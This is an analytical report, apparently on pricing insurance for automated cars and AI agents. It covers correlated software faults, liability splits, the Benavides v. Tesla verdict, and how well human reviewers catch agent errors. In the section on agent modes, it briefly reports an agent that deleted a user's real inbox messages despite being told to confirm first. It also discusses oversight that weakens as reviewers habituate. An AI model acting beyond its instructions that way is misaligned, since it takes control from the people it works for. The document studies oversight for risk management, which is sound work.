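Insurers rely on claims being mostly independent. When one customer's crash doesn't make another's more likely, total claims become more predictable as the number of customers grows. Cars running the same software break this assumption. Otuteye and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats losses as independent although "there is only one driver at play". Actuarial Review's *Navigating the Impact of Vehicle Automation on Commercial Auto Reserving* gives a hypothetical case in which an update makes hundreds of vehicles in several states malfunction at once. AI agents built on the same model could also malfunction at once, across every company using them.

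Growth doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from shared software. Suppose an insurer expects 1,000 claims. If they are independent, the standard deviation is √1,000, or 32 claims, about 3%. If the shared software might also turn out better or worse than expected, typically by 10%, the variance becomes 1,000 + (10% × 1,000)² = 11,000, and the standard deviation 105 claims, or 10.5%. With 100,000 expected claims, independent variation shrinks to 0.3%, but the total is still uncertain by about 10%. This also undermines the standard of 1,082 claims, because no volume of past claims can reliably predict next year's total to within 5% if the software itself may shift by 10%.

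Writers on automation worry about a few very large claims as well as many claims from one fault. Shannon, Jannusch and colleagues (2021), in *Connected and autonomous vehicle injury loss events*, argue that automation could give the distribution of claim sizes a second peak. Most injury claims today are small, and in Ireland only 5% exceed €100,000. If automation prevents minor crashes, the remaining claims will come mostly from severe, unavoidable crashes, with more people in each car, more expensive parts and larger awards against manufacturers. They suggest the share of very large claims could reach 10–40%.

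| Fall in injury crashes | Total cost compared with today | Implied average claim compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 110.4% | 138% |
| 40% | 111.4% | 186% |
| 60% | 92.8% | 232% |
| 80% | 59.9% | 300% |

On these figures, an insurer that cut premiums by 40% because injury crashes had fallen by 40% would collect little more than half of what it needed. But Shannon and colleagues assume the second peak in their scenarios and say they aren't estimating how likely it is. Waymo's crashes causing serious injury or death have fallen further than its injury crashes overall, which points the other way. The argument fits supervised cars better. Emergency braking has already raised the average cost of Mazda's collision claims, and cars using hands-free systems have hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed.

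A shared fault can put a second peak in the distribution of the insurer's yearly claims total, even if every claim is small. If 100,000 cars each drive 6,000 miles a year with the system engaged, and there are 2 claims per million miles at $7,000 each, claims cost $8.4 million a year, or $84 a car. Suppose there is also a 1 in 50 chance each year of a faulty update that causes a claim in one car in 100 before the maker withdraws it. Claims would then total about $8.4 million in most years and about $15.4 million in a year with a faulty update.

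### Loadings, limits and repricing clauses

The faulty update adds $7 million × 1/50 = $140,000 to the expected yearly cost, or $1.40 a car. The insurer must also be able to pay the $7 million when it comes due. If it holds that much extra capital and its investors want 8% a year, that costs $560,000 a year, or $5.60 a car. The total loading is $7 a car, about 8% of the $84. An insurer that added only the expected loss would look profitable in most years and then lose several years of profit at once.

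An aggregate limit caps what the insurer pays for all claims in a policy year. It can work for a company that deploys AI agents, which can keep some of the risk itself. It suits private cars poorly, since a crash victim shouldn't go unpaid because other cars crashed earlier that year. The effect of any limit also depends on how the policy counts occurrences. If 1,000 crashes from one update count as a single occurrence, one deductible and one limit apply to them all. If they count as 1,000 occurrences, a $7,000 deductible applies to each, and the insurer pays nothing if no crash costs more than that. The policy should specify how it counts losses from a shared software fault.

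Reinsurance that pays the part of each claim above $1 million would contribute nothing towards 1,000 claims of $7,000. For those, the insurer needs stop-loss cover, which pays when the yearly total passes a set amount. With a threshold of $11 million, the reinsurer would pay $4.4 million in a year with $15.4 million of claims. But a reinsurer that covers several insurers of the same car faces losses from all of them at once, so it will charge for that concentration or limit it. Before agreeing a price, both companies should add up their exposure to each software version across every policy that depends on it.

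A staged rollout reduces the loss itself. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which a vehicle's use expands only as evidence of safe operation builds up. In the example, releasing the update to 5% of cars first would limit the fault to about 50 claims, or $350,000, if it showed up before the wider release. An insurer could offer a lower loading to a fleet that commits to staged rollouts. Staging helps less with a fault that appears only in winter fog, months after every car has the update.

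A repricing clause lets the insurer change the rate during the policy when the risk changes. Reasonable triggers include a new major version, a change in how the system hands over control, a recall, or an increase of more than 25% in near misses over 30 days. For an AI agent, replacing the underlying model should count as a new version even if the product keeps its name. The clause should set the new rate or the formula for it in advance, and should allow decreases as readily as increases. Otherwise the customer has a reason to delay reporting an update.

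Clauses like these suit commercial fleets, which can postpone an update or negotiate. Private owners often can't choose what the carmaker installs, and insurers in most US states must file their car rates with a regulator. For these owners, the insurer can file a rate for engaged miles that already allows for a bad update, then adjust it at renewal. To act sooner, it can withhold the engaged discount from a new version until it passes the no-worse test, as long as the policy says so from the start. Lemonade already makes its discount depend on a minimum firmware version, so its system can apply such a condition.

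## Allocating the loss between driver, maker and deployer

Every rate so far has been calculated as if one insurer pays the whole claim. In practice, a driver, a carmaker and a fleet operator can all be liable for the same crash, usually with different insurers. Motor insurance covers harm caused by a driver's negligence. Product liability insurance covers companies for harm their products cause, including harm from design defects.

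Suppose a car injures a cyclist who is owed $100,000. If the driver was steering, the driver's motor insurer pays all of it. If a Level 4 system was driving, the maker is probably at fault. Depending on the country, the motor insurer then pays nothing, or pays the full $100,000 and tries to recover it from the maker. If the driver was supervising a Level 2 system, the driver's and maker's insurers may spend years arguing over how much each should pay.

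A deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, can carry both kinds of loss. A robotaxi company that writes its own software needs cover for its vehicles and for its product. A delivery firm that buys its vans and software from others is liable for its own staff, but has to recover the cost of software faults from its supplier. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the British government expects operators of driverless services to need business insurance on top of motor insurance, and that fleet policies may also cover remote staff who step in.

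### Who pays the victim first

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the motor insurer to compensate the victims of a crash that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker. The UK transport department's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that a single policy has to cover both the person's driving and the system's, so victims don't have to wait while lawyers work out who had control.

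Under the British rule, a person injured when their car steers itself into a tree may also be able to claim from the motor insurer, whereas compulsory motor cover doesn't compensate a driver who steers into the tree. The same crash therefore costs the insurer more in automated mode until it recovers the money from the maker. Compensation may be lower if the owner skipped a software update, and the department expects courts to decide this case by case.

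The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person at the wheel the user-in-charge. *Driverless taxis could be on UK roads by 2026*, a guide by the law firm Bolt Burdon Kemp, describes this person as free of civil and criminal liability while the car properly drives itself. That reading looks too broad on civil claims, because the immunity sits in the Act's provisions on criminal liability. The protection can end if the person ignores a transition demand, the British term for a takeover request, and the car crashes after the time allowed for taking over. The same insurance policy pays either way, so the person's liability mainly affects the insurer's chance of recovering money from the maker. The maker can blame a person who ignored the demand, but may still owe a share because the car must also cope safely with someone who doesn't respond.

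None of this is fully in force, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation of the 2024 Act in the second half of 2027. Driver assistance stays outside the regime, and drivers who use it remain liable for their own negligence. From 7 January 2027, new regulations will restrict how companies market driver assistance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The aim is to stop buyers mistaking it for self-driving.

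Germany reaches a similar result through the car's keeper, who is usually its owner. Under the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is liable for injuries the car causes even without fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurer pays. Since 2017 the Act has let a Level 3 driver look away from the road, but the driver must retake control without delay when the system signals, or when it obviously can no longer handle the driving. A driver who follows those rules isn't negligent, yet the keeper's insurer still pays the victim. The cap on the keeper's no-fault liability for deaths and injuries also doubles, from €5 million to €10 million per crash, when an automated driving function causes the harm. An insurer that prices Level 3 miles from crash frequency alone would miss the effect of this higher cap.

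The insurer can then pursue the maker, which should become easier in the EU. Member countries must apply a new product liability directive to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence. Cars already on the road by then stay under the old rules.

In the US, the allocation of liability varies by state. APCIA's *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), a presentation to state legislators by an insurers' association, lists the options for automated driving. States could extend the motor policy as Britain does, judge the system by a negligence standard, set up compensation funds, or make special rules for makers, ranging from strict liability to immunity. APCIA opposes blanket immunity for makers and strict liability for makers or owners. It also wants a separate insurance requirement for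 makers that applies while a Level 4 or 5 system is engaged. Like APCIA, NAMIC wants liability to stay in state law, and it expects that crashes involving automated vehicles will often lead to claims on several policies.

How much of a driver's share a victim can collect depends on state insurance minimums. Since 2025, California has required drivers to carry $30,000 of cover for one person's injuries, $60,000 for all injuries in a crash and $15,000 for property damage. Companies that test automated vehicles there must be able to cover $5 million. A victim with $2 million of losses therefore has a strong reason to look for a fault in the software.

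Some states also let a victim collect more from a defendant than its share of the fault. In California, each defendant can owe all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of the rest. If half of the $2 million is economic loss and the maker is 33% at fault, the maker could owe up to $1.33 million, or two thirds of the total. In Florida, it would owe $660,000. A product liability insurer has to price what its customer will pay, which can be double the customer's share of the fault multiplied by the total damages.

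### A jury divides the blame

*Benavides v. Tesla* produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Model S through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

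In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The plaintiffs said the car lacked a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla said McGee alone was to blame.

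Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) puts the full compensatory damages at $59 million for the Benavides estate and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share came to $19.5 million and $23.1 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused in February to overturn the verdict, and quotes Tesla's argument that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Tesla has appealed, and the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla.

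The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the division of fault. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis when the jury mainly blamed the driver. Electrek reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the whole judgment reversed, or else punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's $42.6 million share of compensatory damages. That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. Florida generally doesn't allow insurance for punitive damages over a company's own misconduct, so a product liability insurer would mostly be pricing the compensatory share and the cost of the defence.

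An underwriter shouldn't use 33% as the maker's share of every Level 2 crash. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, but most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, as Marquette Law School points out. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from the maker. The model year also matters. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the missing features weren't standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a car by the technology of its time. That defence is weaker for a new car, because cameras that monitor the driver are now much more common.

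There are few other verdicts from which to set the share. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case over a Model S that hit a fire engine at about 70 mph with Autopilot on, and the terms are confidential. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes this as Tesla's usual approach to fatal Autopilot and FSD cases. Outside insurers therefore never learn what most of these claims cost the maker.

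### Putting the share into the premium

A motor insurer can allow for all this with one more step after estimating the loss in each mode:

insurer's cost in a mode = expected loss × (1 − maker's share × recovery rate) + legal costs

The recovery rate is the part of the maker's share that the insurer gets back. Where the victim collects the maker's share directly, as in Florida, the rate is effectively 100%, although the insurer may still have to pay lawyers to establish that share. The maker's share should be measured as a share of dollars rather than claims, because few people sue a carmaker over minor damage.

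The table takes the one-car pure premium of $255 from the earlier worked example and divides it using invented shares, once for driver assistance and once for a Level 3 system. A real Level 3 system would have different losses, but keeping them the same isolates the effect of liability.

| | Expected loss | Maker's share, driver assistance | Maker's part | Maker's share, Level 3 | Maker's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
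| Manual miles | $144 | 0% | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| Engaged miles | $84 | 20% | $16.80 | 90% | $75.60 |
| Handoffs | $27 | 30% | $8.10 | 30% | $8.10 |
| Total | $255 | | $24.90 | | $83.70 |

Suppose the insurer pays every claim first and recovers 60% of what the maker owes. Each recovery attempt costs $1,500, the same invented price used earlier for an expert review. The car has 0.015 expected claims a year from engaged miles and handoffs, so pursuing all of them costs $22.50 a year.

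With driver assistance, the insurer would spend $22.50 to recover $14.94, which raises its cost to about $263. It does better to pursue only large claims. If one claim in ten accounts for half the cost, pursuing just those recovers $7.47 for $2.25 in fees and lowers the insurer's cost to about $250. Shifting blame to the maker therefore saves about 2%. Since hardly any of Lemonade's half-price discount for FSD could come from making Tesla pay, the discount has to come from fewer or cheaper crashes.

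With the Level 3 shares, nearly every claim is worth pursuing. Per car each year, the insurer recovers $50.22, spends $22.50 on recovery and has a net cost of about $227. If the maker agreed in advance to repay its share without a dispute, the net cost would be $171.30. Disputes therefore cost the motor insurer about $56 a year per car, which leaves plenty of room to negotiate such an agreement.

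The contract of sale can limit what an insurer recovers from the maker. Brett Odom of NAMIC writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact* (2025) that many makers require buyers to sign an agreement not to hold them responsible. An insurer usually recovers money through its customer's rights, so a valid waiver could reduce the recovery rate to zero for damage to the customer's own car. The waiver wouldn't normally bind an injured stranger. The underwriter should read the sale terms before assuming any recovery.

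Based on the same table, the maker's insurer would expect to pay $24.9 million a year, before legal costs, for a million cars with driver assistance. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages in Benavides is more than a year and a half of those payments, so the maker's premium depends mainly on rare, severe crashes. A deployer that makes its own system bears the whole $255 and gains nothing from having two insurers dispute how to split it, so one policy covering both kinds of liability would be cheaper.

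### The dispute over the log

Recovery depends on records that the maker usually holds. NAMIC asks for timely, complete crash data for underwriting and rating as well as claims. APCIA asks for a way to identify which driving systems and software version a car has. It also wants access to crash data, images and video on reasonable terms, and likens the system's record to a driver's recollection of the crash.

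Makers have several reasons to limit access to the data. According to Odom, they use it to improve their software and map roads, so it has commercial value. It is also bulky, at an estimated four terabytes a day for a typical automated vehicle. Slaughter and May reports that makers in Britain have asked for data sharing to be proportionate. Privacy is a stronger objection, because a full log shows where people go, and many owners say the data belongs to them. To address this, APCIA proposes letting owners authorise sharing, which is how Lemonade already gets its mileage records from Tesla.

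Makers also have reason to be cautious because an insurer can use the log to demand money from the company that supplied it, though these sources don't list this reason. Withholding the log is risky too. In discussing the punitive damages in the Benavides case, Marquette Law School mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data.

A short record of control changes, takeover requests and collisions would settle many claims. Britain's Law Commissions recommended storing at least the date, time and place at which a self-driving feature switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or detects a collision. German law already requires Level 3 cars to store the time and position of each change of control and takeover request, and gives victims a right to the data when they need it for a claim. In *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?*, a blog post sponsored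 by a law firm, Allchorne (2026) advises insurers to limit their requests to core data sets where possible.

That is good advice for claims, but pricing also requires knowing how many miles cars that didn't crash drove in each mode. Insurers would get further by asking makers separately for monthly mileage by mode and road type, which reveals far less than video or a location history. In return, they could offer makers a fixed split of losses that occur while the system is engaged. The insurer would then need to know only which mode the car was in, and the maker would no longer be handing over evidence for a lawsuit against itself.

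## Pricing AI agents that work with human approval

The formula for a car that shares control also works for a software agent, once the insurer replaces driving modes and miles with equivalents for office work. The main difference is that an agent can hold a payment for an hour until a person has reviewed it, while a car approaching roadworks at 116 km/h can't pause for someone to decide. The reviewer can stop an error before it causes a loss, so the price of insuring an agent depends heavily on how often reviewers catch mistakes in time.

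### Modes for software agents

| Mode | Who acts | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Person | Does the work, using the agent's draft |
| Approval | Agent | Accepts or rejects each action before it happens |
| Interruptible | Agent | Watches and can stop the agent |
| Unattended | Agent | Checks some or all of the work afterwards |
| Handoff | Agent, then person | Takes over an unfinished task |

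An agent that handles refunds for a shop could share control with a clerk or hand it over in several ways. It could draft a refund for the clerk to issue, issue one after the clerk clicks "approve", issue refunds while the clerk watches a live list, or issue them overnight for someone to check the next morning. It could also pass a difficult customer to the clerk.

Some products already have separate modes for human involvement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two settings in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. Under "user confirmation", a person only approves a proposed action. Under "return of control", a person changes the details or adds information before the action goes ahead, which is closer to a handoff.

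An insurer should assign a mode to each action, because one agent can use several modes within a minute. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, reads files and edits its own project freely, while a second AI model checks riskier actions such as running commands. An insurer should count those riskier actions as unattended, since no person has to watch them, but give credit for the errors that the second model stops.

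The insurer should also label modes by what the software enforces. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. Her instruction did not keep the agent from running unattended, so the insurer should label its mode as unattended.

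Human approval can be a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent with pro forma approval as more autonomous than its settings suggest. An insurer can get the same price by still classifying the agent as working with human approval but raising its loss rate, as it could for a car whose driver stops watching the road.

Handoffs need their own charge, as they do in cars, although the danger is usually losing information rather than time. Suppose the agent passes 20,000 cases a year to clerks, and in 1 case in 500 the clerk doesn't see that the agent has already paid, and pays again. At $60 each, the 40 duplicate payments cost $2,400 a year.

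### Choosing a unit of exposure

| Unit | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, such as customer cases | Easy to count and steady when the software changes | Treats a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund alike |
| Actions | Matches the point where errors and approvals happen | Depends on how the software divides up the work |
| Money moved | Tracks the size of possible losses | Misses harm that involves no payment |

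Counting every action would be a poor basis for pricing. An update that makes the agent look up a customer's order history before each refund could double its actions without adding any refunds. Actions also vary widely in the damage they can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls, the steps in which an agent uses an outside program, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. According to the same study, counting tool calls gives extra weight to long jobs with many small steps, such as software engineering.

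The amount of money moved is a better measure for payments, but it doesn't capture the harm when an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company.

The most practical unit for pricing is probably the consequential action, which is one that moves money, sends something outside the company, or changes or deletes a record. The insurer should sort these actions into bands by size. It should also count each payment or record separately, or a deployer could put 500 refunds into one command and report one action.

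### What the reviewer is worth

Claim frequency for an agent has two parts, the rate at which it makes errors and the share of errors that get past the reviewer. The catch rate is the share that the reviewer stops:

loss = actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × cost per error

Suppose the refund agent makes a million refunds a year. It issues small ones without review, and a clerk has to approve each large one. All figures are invented.

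| | Actions | Error rate | Errors | Catch rate | Cost per error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds | 900,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 450 | 0% | $40 | $18,000 |
| Large refunds, careful clerks | 100,000 | 1 in 200 | 500 | 80% | $900 | $90,000 |
| Large refunds, careless clerks | 100,000 | 1 in 200 | 500 | 40% | $900 | $270,000 |

The total is $108,000 with careful clerks and $288,000 with careless ones, even though the agent is the same and makes 950 errors in both cases. Each additional percentage point of catch rate lowers the total by $4,500 a year. An underwriter who examines the software closely but asks only whether a human approves large refunds therefore misses the catch rate, which is the most important number.

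Reviewing the small refunds as well would cost more than it saves. At 30 seconds each and $30 an hour, checking 900,000 refunds would cost $225,000 and save at most $18,000. Checking the large ones costs $25,000 and saves $180,000 even if the clerks are careless.

Too much review can raise losses if people pay less attention as they check more cases. Suppose the company lowers its threshold so that clerks check 300,000 refunds, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. Losses on the original large refunds double to $180,000, while the 200,000 extra checks stop about 60 small errors and save $2,400.

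An insurer that uses an average catch rate can also underestimate losses if clerks miss more of the expensive errors. Suppose 450 of the 500 errors on large refunds cost $500 each and the other 50 cost $4,500 each, so the average is still $900. If clerks stop 85% of the cheaper errors but only 35% of the expensive ones, they stop 80% overall, but the loss is $180,000 instead of the $90,000 calculated from the averages. The insurer should therefore weight the catch rate by the dollar cost of each error.

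### Catch rates in experiments

Two 2026 experiments measured how many bad actions people stop. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent, with half of them breaking the user's instructions (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The last column applies each result to the 500 errors on large refunds.

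| Study and method | Bad actions stopped | Loss on large refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: short description of the action | 45% | $248,000 |
| Same, with the action's exact details | 57% | $195,000 |
| Same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | $146,000 |
| Same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 76% | $109,000 |
| Yan: person approves every action | 60% | $182,000 |
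| AI model allows some actions, person decides the rest | 54% | $207,000 |
| Person writes standing rules in advance | 40% | $272,000 |

Changing the approval screen alone reduces the loss from $248,000 to $109,000, so an underwriter could reasonably ask to see the screen. It is uncertain whether showing the combined effect works better than showing the full log. After adjustment, the combined-effect screen could have led to anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log to 4 points more. The median decision took 33 seconds with the combined-effect screen, compared with 16 seconds with the short description, and people using the combined-effect screen approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%. A deployer might drop a screen that slows down legitimate refunds.

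In Yan's experiment, the AI model flagged all seven bad actions for a person to decide, and people approved 46% of them. A screening model therefore adds little if it only refers suspicious actions to someone who clicks "allow". Standing rules did worst because most people didn't use them to make decisions in advance. Of 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask each time, and when it asked, people approved two thirds of the bad actions. Approval rates also varied widely by type of action. Among people who decided on each action individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post saying the user was travelling.

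Both experiments differ from a refund desk. Their bad requests were far more common than 1 in 200, and people probably look less carefully for errors they rarely see. On the other hand, the participants had nothing at stake, while a clerk who approves a bad refund may have to explain it.

Reviewers' opinions of their own work are poor evidence of how well they review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 47.7% of surveyed software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people on programming tasks in which the agent's work sometimes contained hidden defects, and participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

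### Supervision in everyday use

Data from real use show how often people approve, interrupt or switch approval off. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Whether that is careless depends on how many of the requests were wrong. In the refund example, only 1 in 200 large refunds is wrong, so a perfect clerk would approve 99.5% of them.

Many people stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Suppose approval stops 60% of bad actions, close to Yan's result, and no one stops any in sessions without approval. As the share of unapproved sessions rises from 20% to 40%, the overall catch rate drops from 48% to 36% and losses rise by 23%. An annual premium based on the customer's first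 month would not reflect this increase.

Interruptions partly make up for the loss of step-by-step approval. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, or stretches of work between the user's messages, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so users stopped errors less often than they interrupted.

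Across Anthropic's wider traffic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. If complex tasks also produce more errors, an insurer that multiplies the average error rate by the average share of errors missed will set the price too low. Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, so the shares may be quite different for a bank's agents.

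*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do. Nobody counted the sessions without harm, so these reports can't be used to calculate a loss rate with approval on or off.

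The best evidence that review weakens with practice comes from open-source software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, done by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

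The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule this out. Better code would reduce the price of insurance by lowering the error rate, whereas weaker review would increase it by lowering the catch rate. Only a direct test of reviewers can distinguish the two explanations.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

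The simplest test of human approval is to plant known errors in the review queue and count how many the reviewers stop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* adds that the system must block a planted action even if a reviewer approves it.

A modest number of planted errors is enough to set a first price. If clerks stop 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%, which puts the loss on large refunds between about $60,000 and $130,000. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, the loss range narrows to roughly $74,000 to $109,000.

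The planted errors have to resemble real ones in type and size, or reviewers will learn to spot the test. The insurer or an outside tester should choose them, because a deployer could choose easy ones. Testing also has to continue through the year. Planted errors probably keep reviewers alert, so a single week of testing before renewal would overstate how well they catch errors the rest of the year.

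For a customer with no test result, an insurer could start from the 45% catch rate that Hossain and colleagues measured with a plain prompt. In the refund example, that gives $2.48 for each large refund, compared with 90 cents for clerks who have tested at 80%. The difference gives the deployer a good reason to run the test.

### A rate that changes by stage

In a medical pilot in Utah, an AI agent moves in planned stages from needing doctors' approval beforehand to having its work reviewed afterwards. In October 2026 the state let Nolla Health's AI issue initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription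 before the patient gets it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, and each doctor independently spots 80% of errors. An error costs nothing if a doctor stops it before the patient gets the prescription, $50 if a doctor corrects it within a week, $100 within a month and $200 if nobody corrects it.

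| Stage | Calculation | Expected loss per 1,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Two doctors approve first | 0.8 × $200 | $160 |
| One doctor reviews everything afterwards | 16 × $50 + 4 × $200 | $1,600 |
| One doctor reviews a 10% sample | 1.6 × $100 + 18.4 × $200 | $3,840 |

The AI performs equally well at every stage, but the loss in the last stage is 24 times the loss in the first. Reviewing side effects would lower the loss in the last stage. After-the-fact review reduces the cost of each error but doesn't make errors less frequent, so it belongs in the cost per error, not the catch rate.

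An insurer should therefore quote a rate for each stage in advance. It shouldn't use a clean claims record from the first stage to price the next, because that record mostly reflects the doctors. Before moving to the next stage, Nolla must show 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. A hundred patients without a serious event only makes rates above about 3% implausible. An AI that seriously harmed 1 patient in 200 would have a 61% chance of passing that part of the test.

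The doctors' disagreements with the AI are more informative than insurance claims. In a separate Utah pilot, another company's AI, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the sample was small and the company's own physicians reviewed the renewals. The 9% disagreement rate is also not a rate of harm, because the disagreements analysed in the early months ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

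Two independent reviewers also let an insurer estimate how many errors both of them miss. Suppose one doctor flags 80 errors, the other flags 70, and 56 are on both lists. The first doctor caught 56 of the second's 70, or 80%. If the first doctor caught 80% of all errors, the total is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The doctors flagged 94 between them, so about six got past both. The method undercounts if both doctors tend to miss the same difficult cases, and Nolla's first 100 patients would yield too few errors for it to work. A company with thousands of reviewed decisions could use it without planting errors.

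### The insurance market in late 2026

The owner's existing insurance policies may not cover the refund agent's losses. Cyber insurance usually covers a security event, such as a hacker breaking in, but an agent that pays the wrong customer is using access the company gave it. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), the head of the AI insurer Armilla says the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials.

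Cyber insurers, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, are reviewing their policy wording, and most are clarifying how existing cover applies to AI without adding exclusions. QBE says its cyber policy still covers an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions, one for losses that a single AI model causes at many companies at once, and another for losses from an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision. The second would exclude much of the loss priced in the refund example.

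AI exclusions are more developed in other types of insurance, though still not the norm. *Managing risk in a new technology*, a guide from the large insurance broker Lockton, reports that Berkley has written an absolute AI exclusion that could apply to its cover for directors, employment disputes and fiduciary duties. Hamilton has a generative AI exclusion that could limit professional liability cover. ISO, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 2026.

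Specialist policies fill some of the gaps. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a stand-alone policy for small firms that covers liability for AI agents in situations that standard cyber and general liability policies don't cover (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). According to Lockton, Armilla covers other people's claims arising from model errors and data leaks, and Mayflower sells a policy that pays when an existing insurer refuses an AI-related claim. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model performs below thresholds agreed in advance.

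An insurer could apply a threshold like aiSure's to human review and base the premium on the share of errors reviewers catch in quarterly tests. Raising the premium after a failed test would be better than cancelling cover, because cancellation would leave the company uninsured when its reviewers had stopped paying attention.

Underwriters do not yet ask how carefully people review an AI agent's work. Lockton says some ask which AI tools a company has approved, who may use them and for what, how it trains staff, how it protects data, what its vendor contracts say, and whether people can escalate complaints about AI. These questions show whether a company has rules, but a company could answer all of them well while its clerks approve every request in two seconds. Lockton's descriptions of the specialist policies give no rates, so a buyer can't tell from them whether better review lowers the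 premium.

In November, Lockton warned that transactions by autonomous agents could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). An underwriter could start by asking which actions wait for approval, how many each reviewer handles in an hour, who can switch approval off, and how many planted errors the reviewers stopped in the last test.

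### Where the car comparison fails

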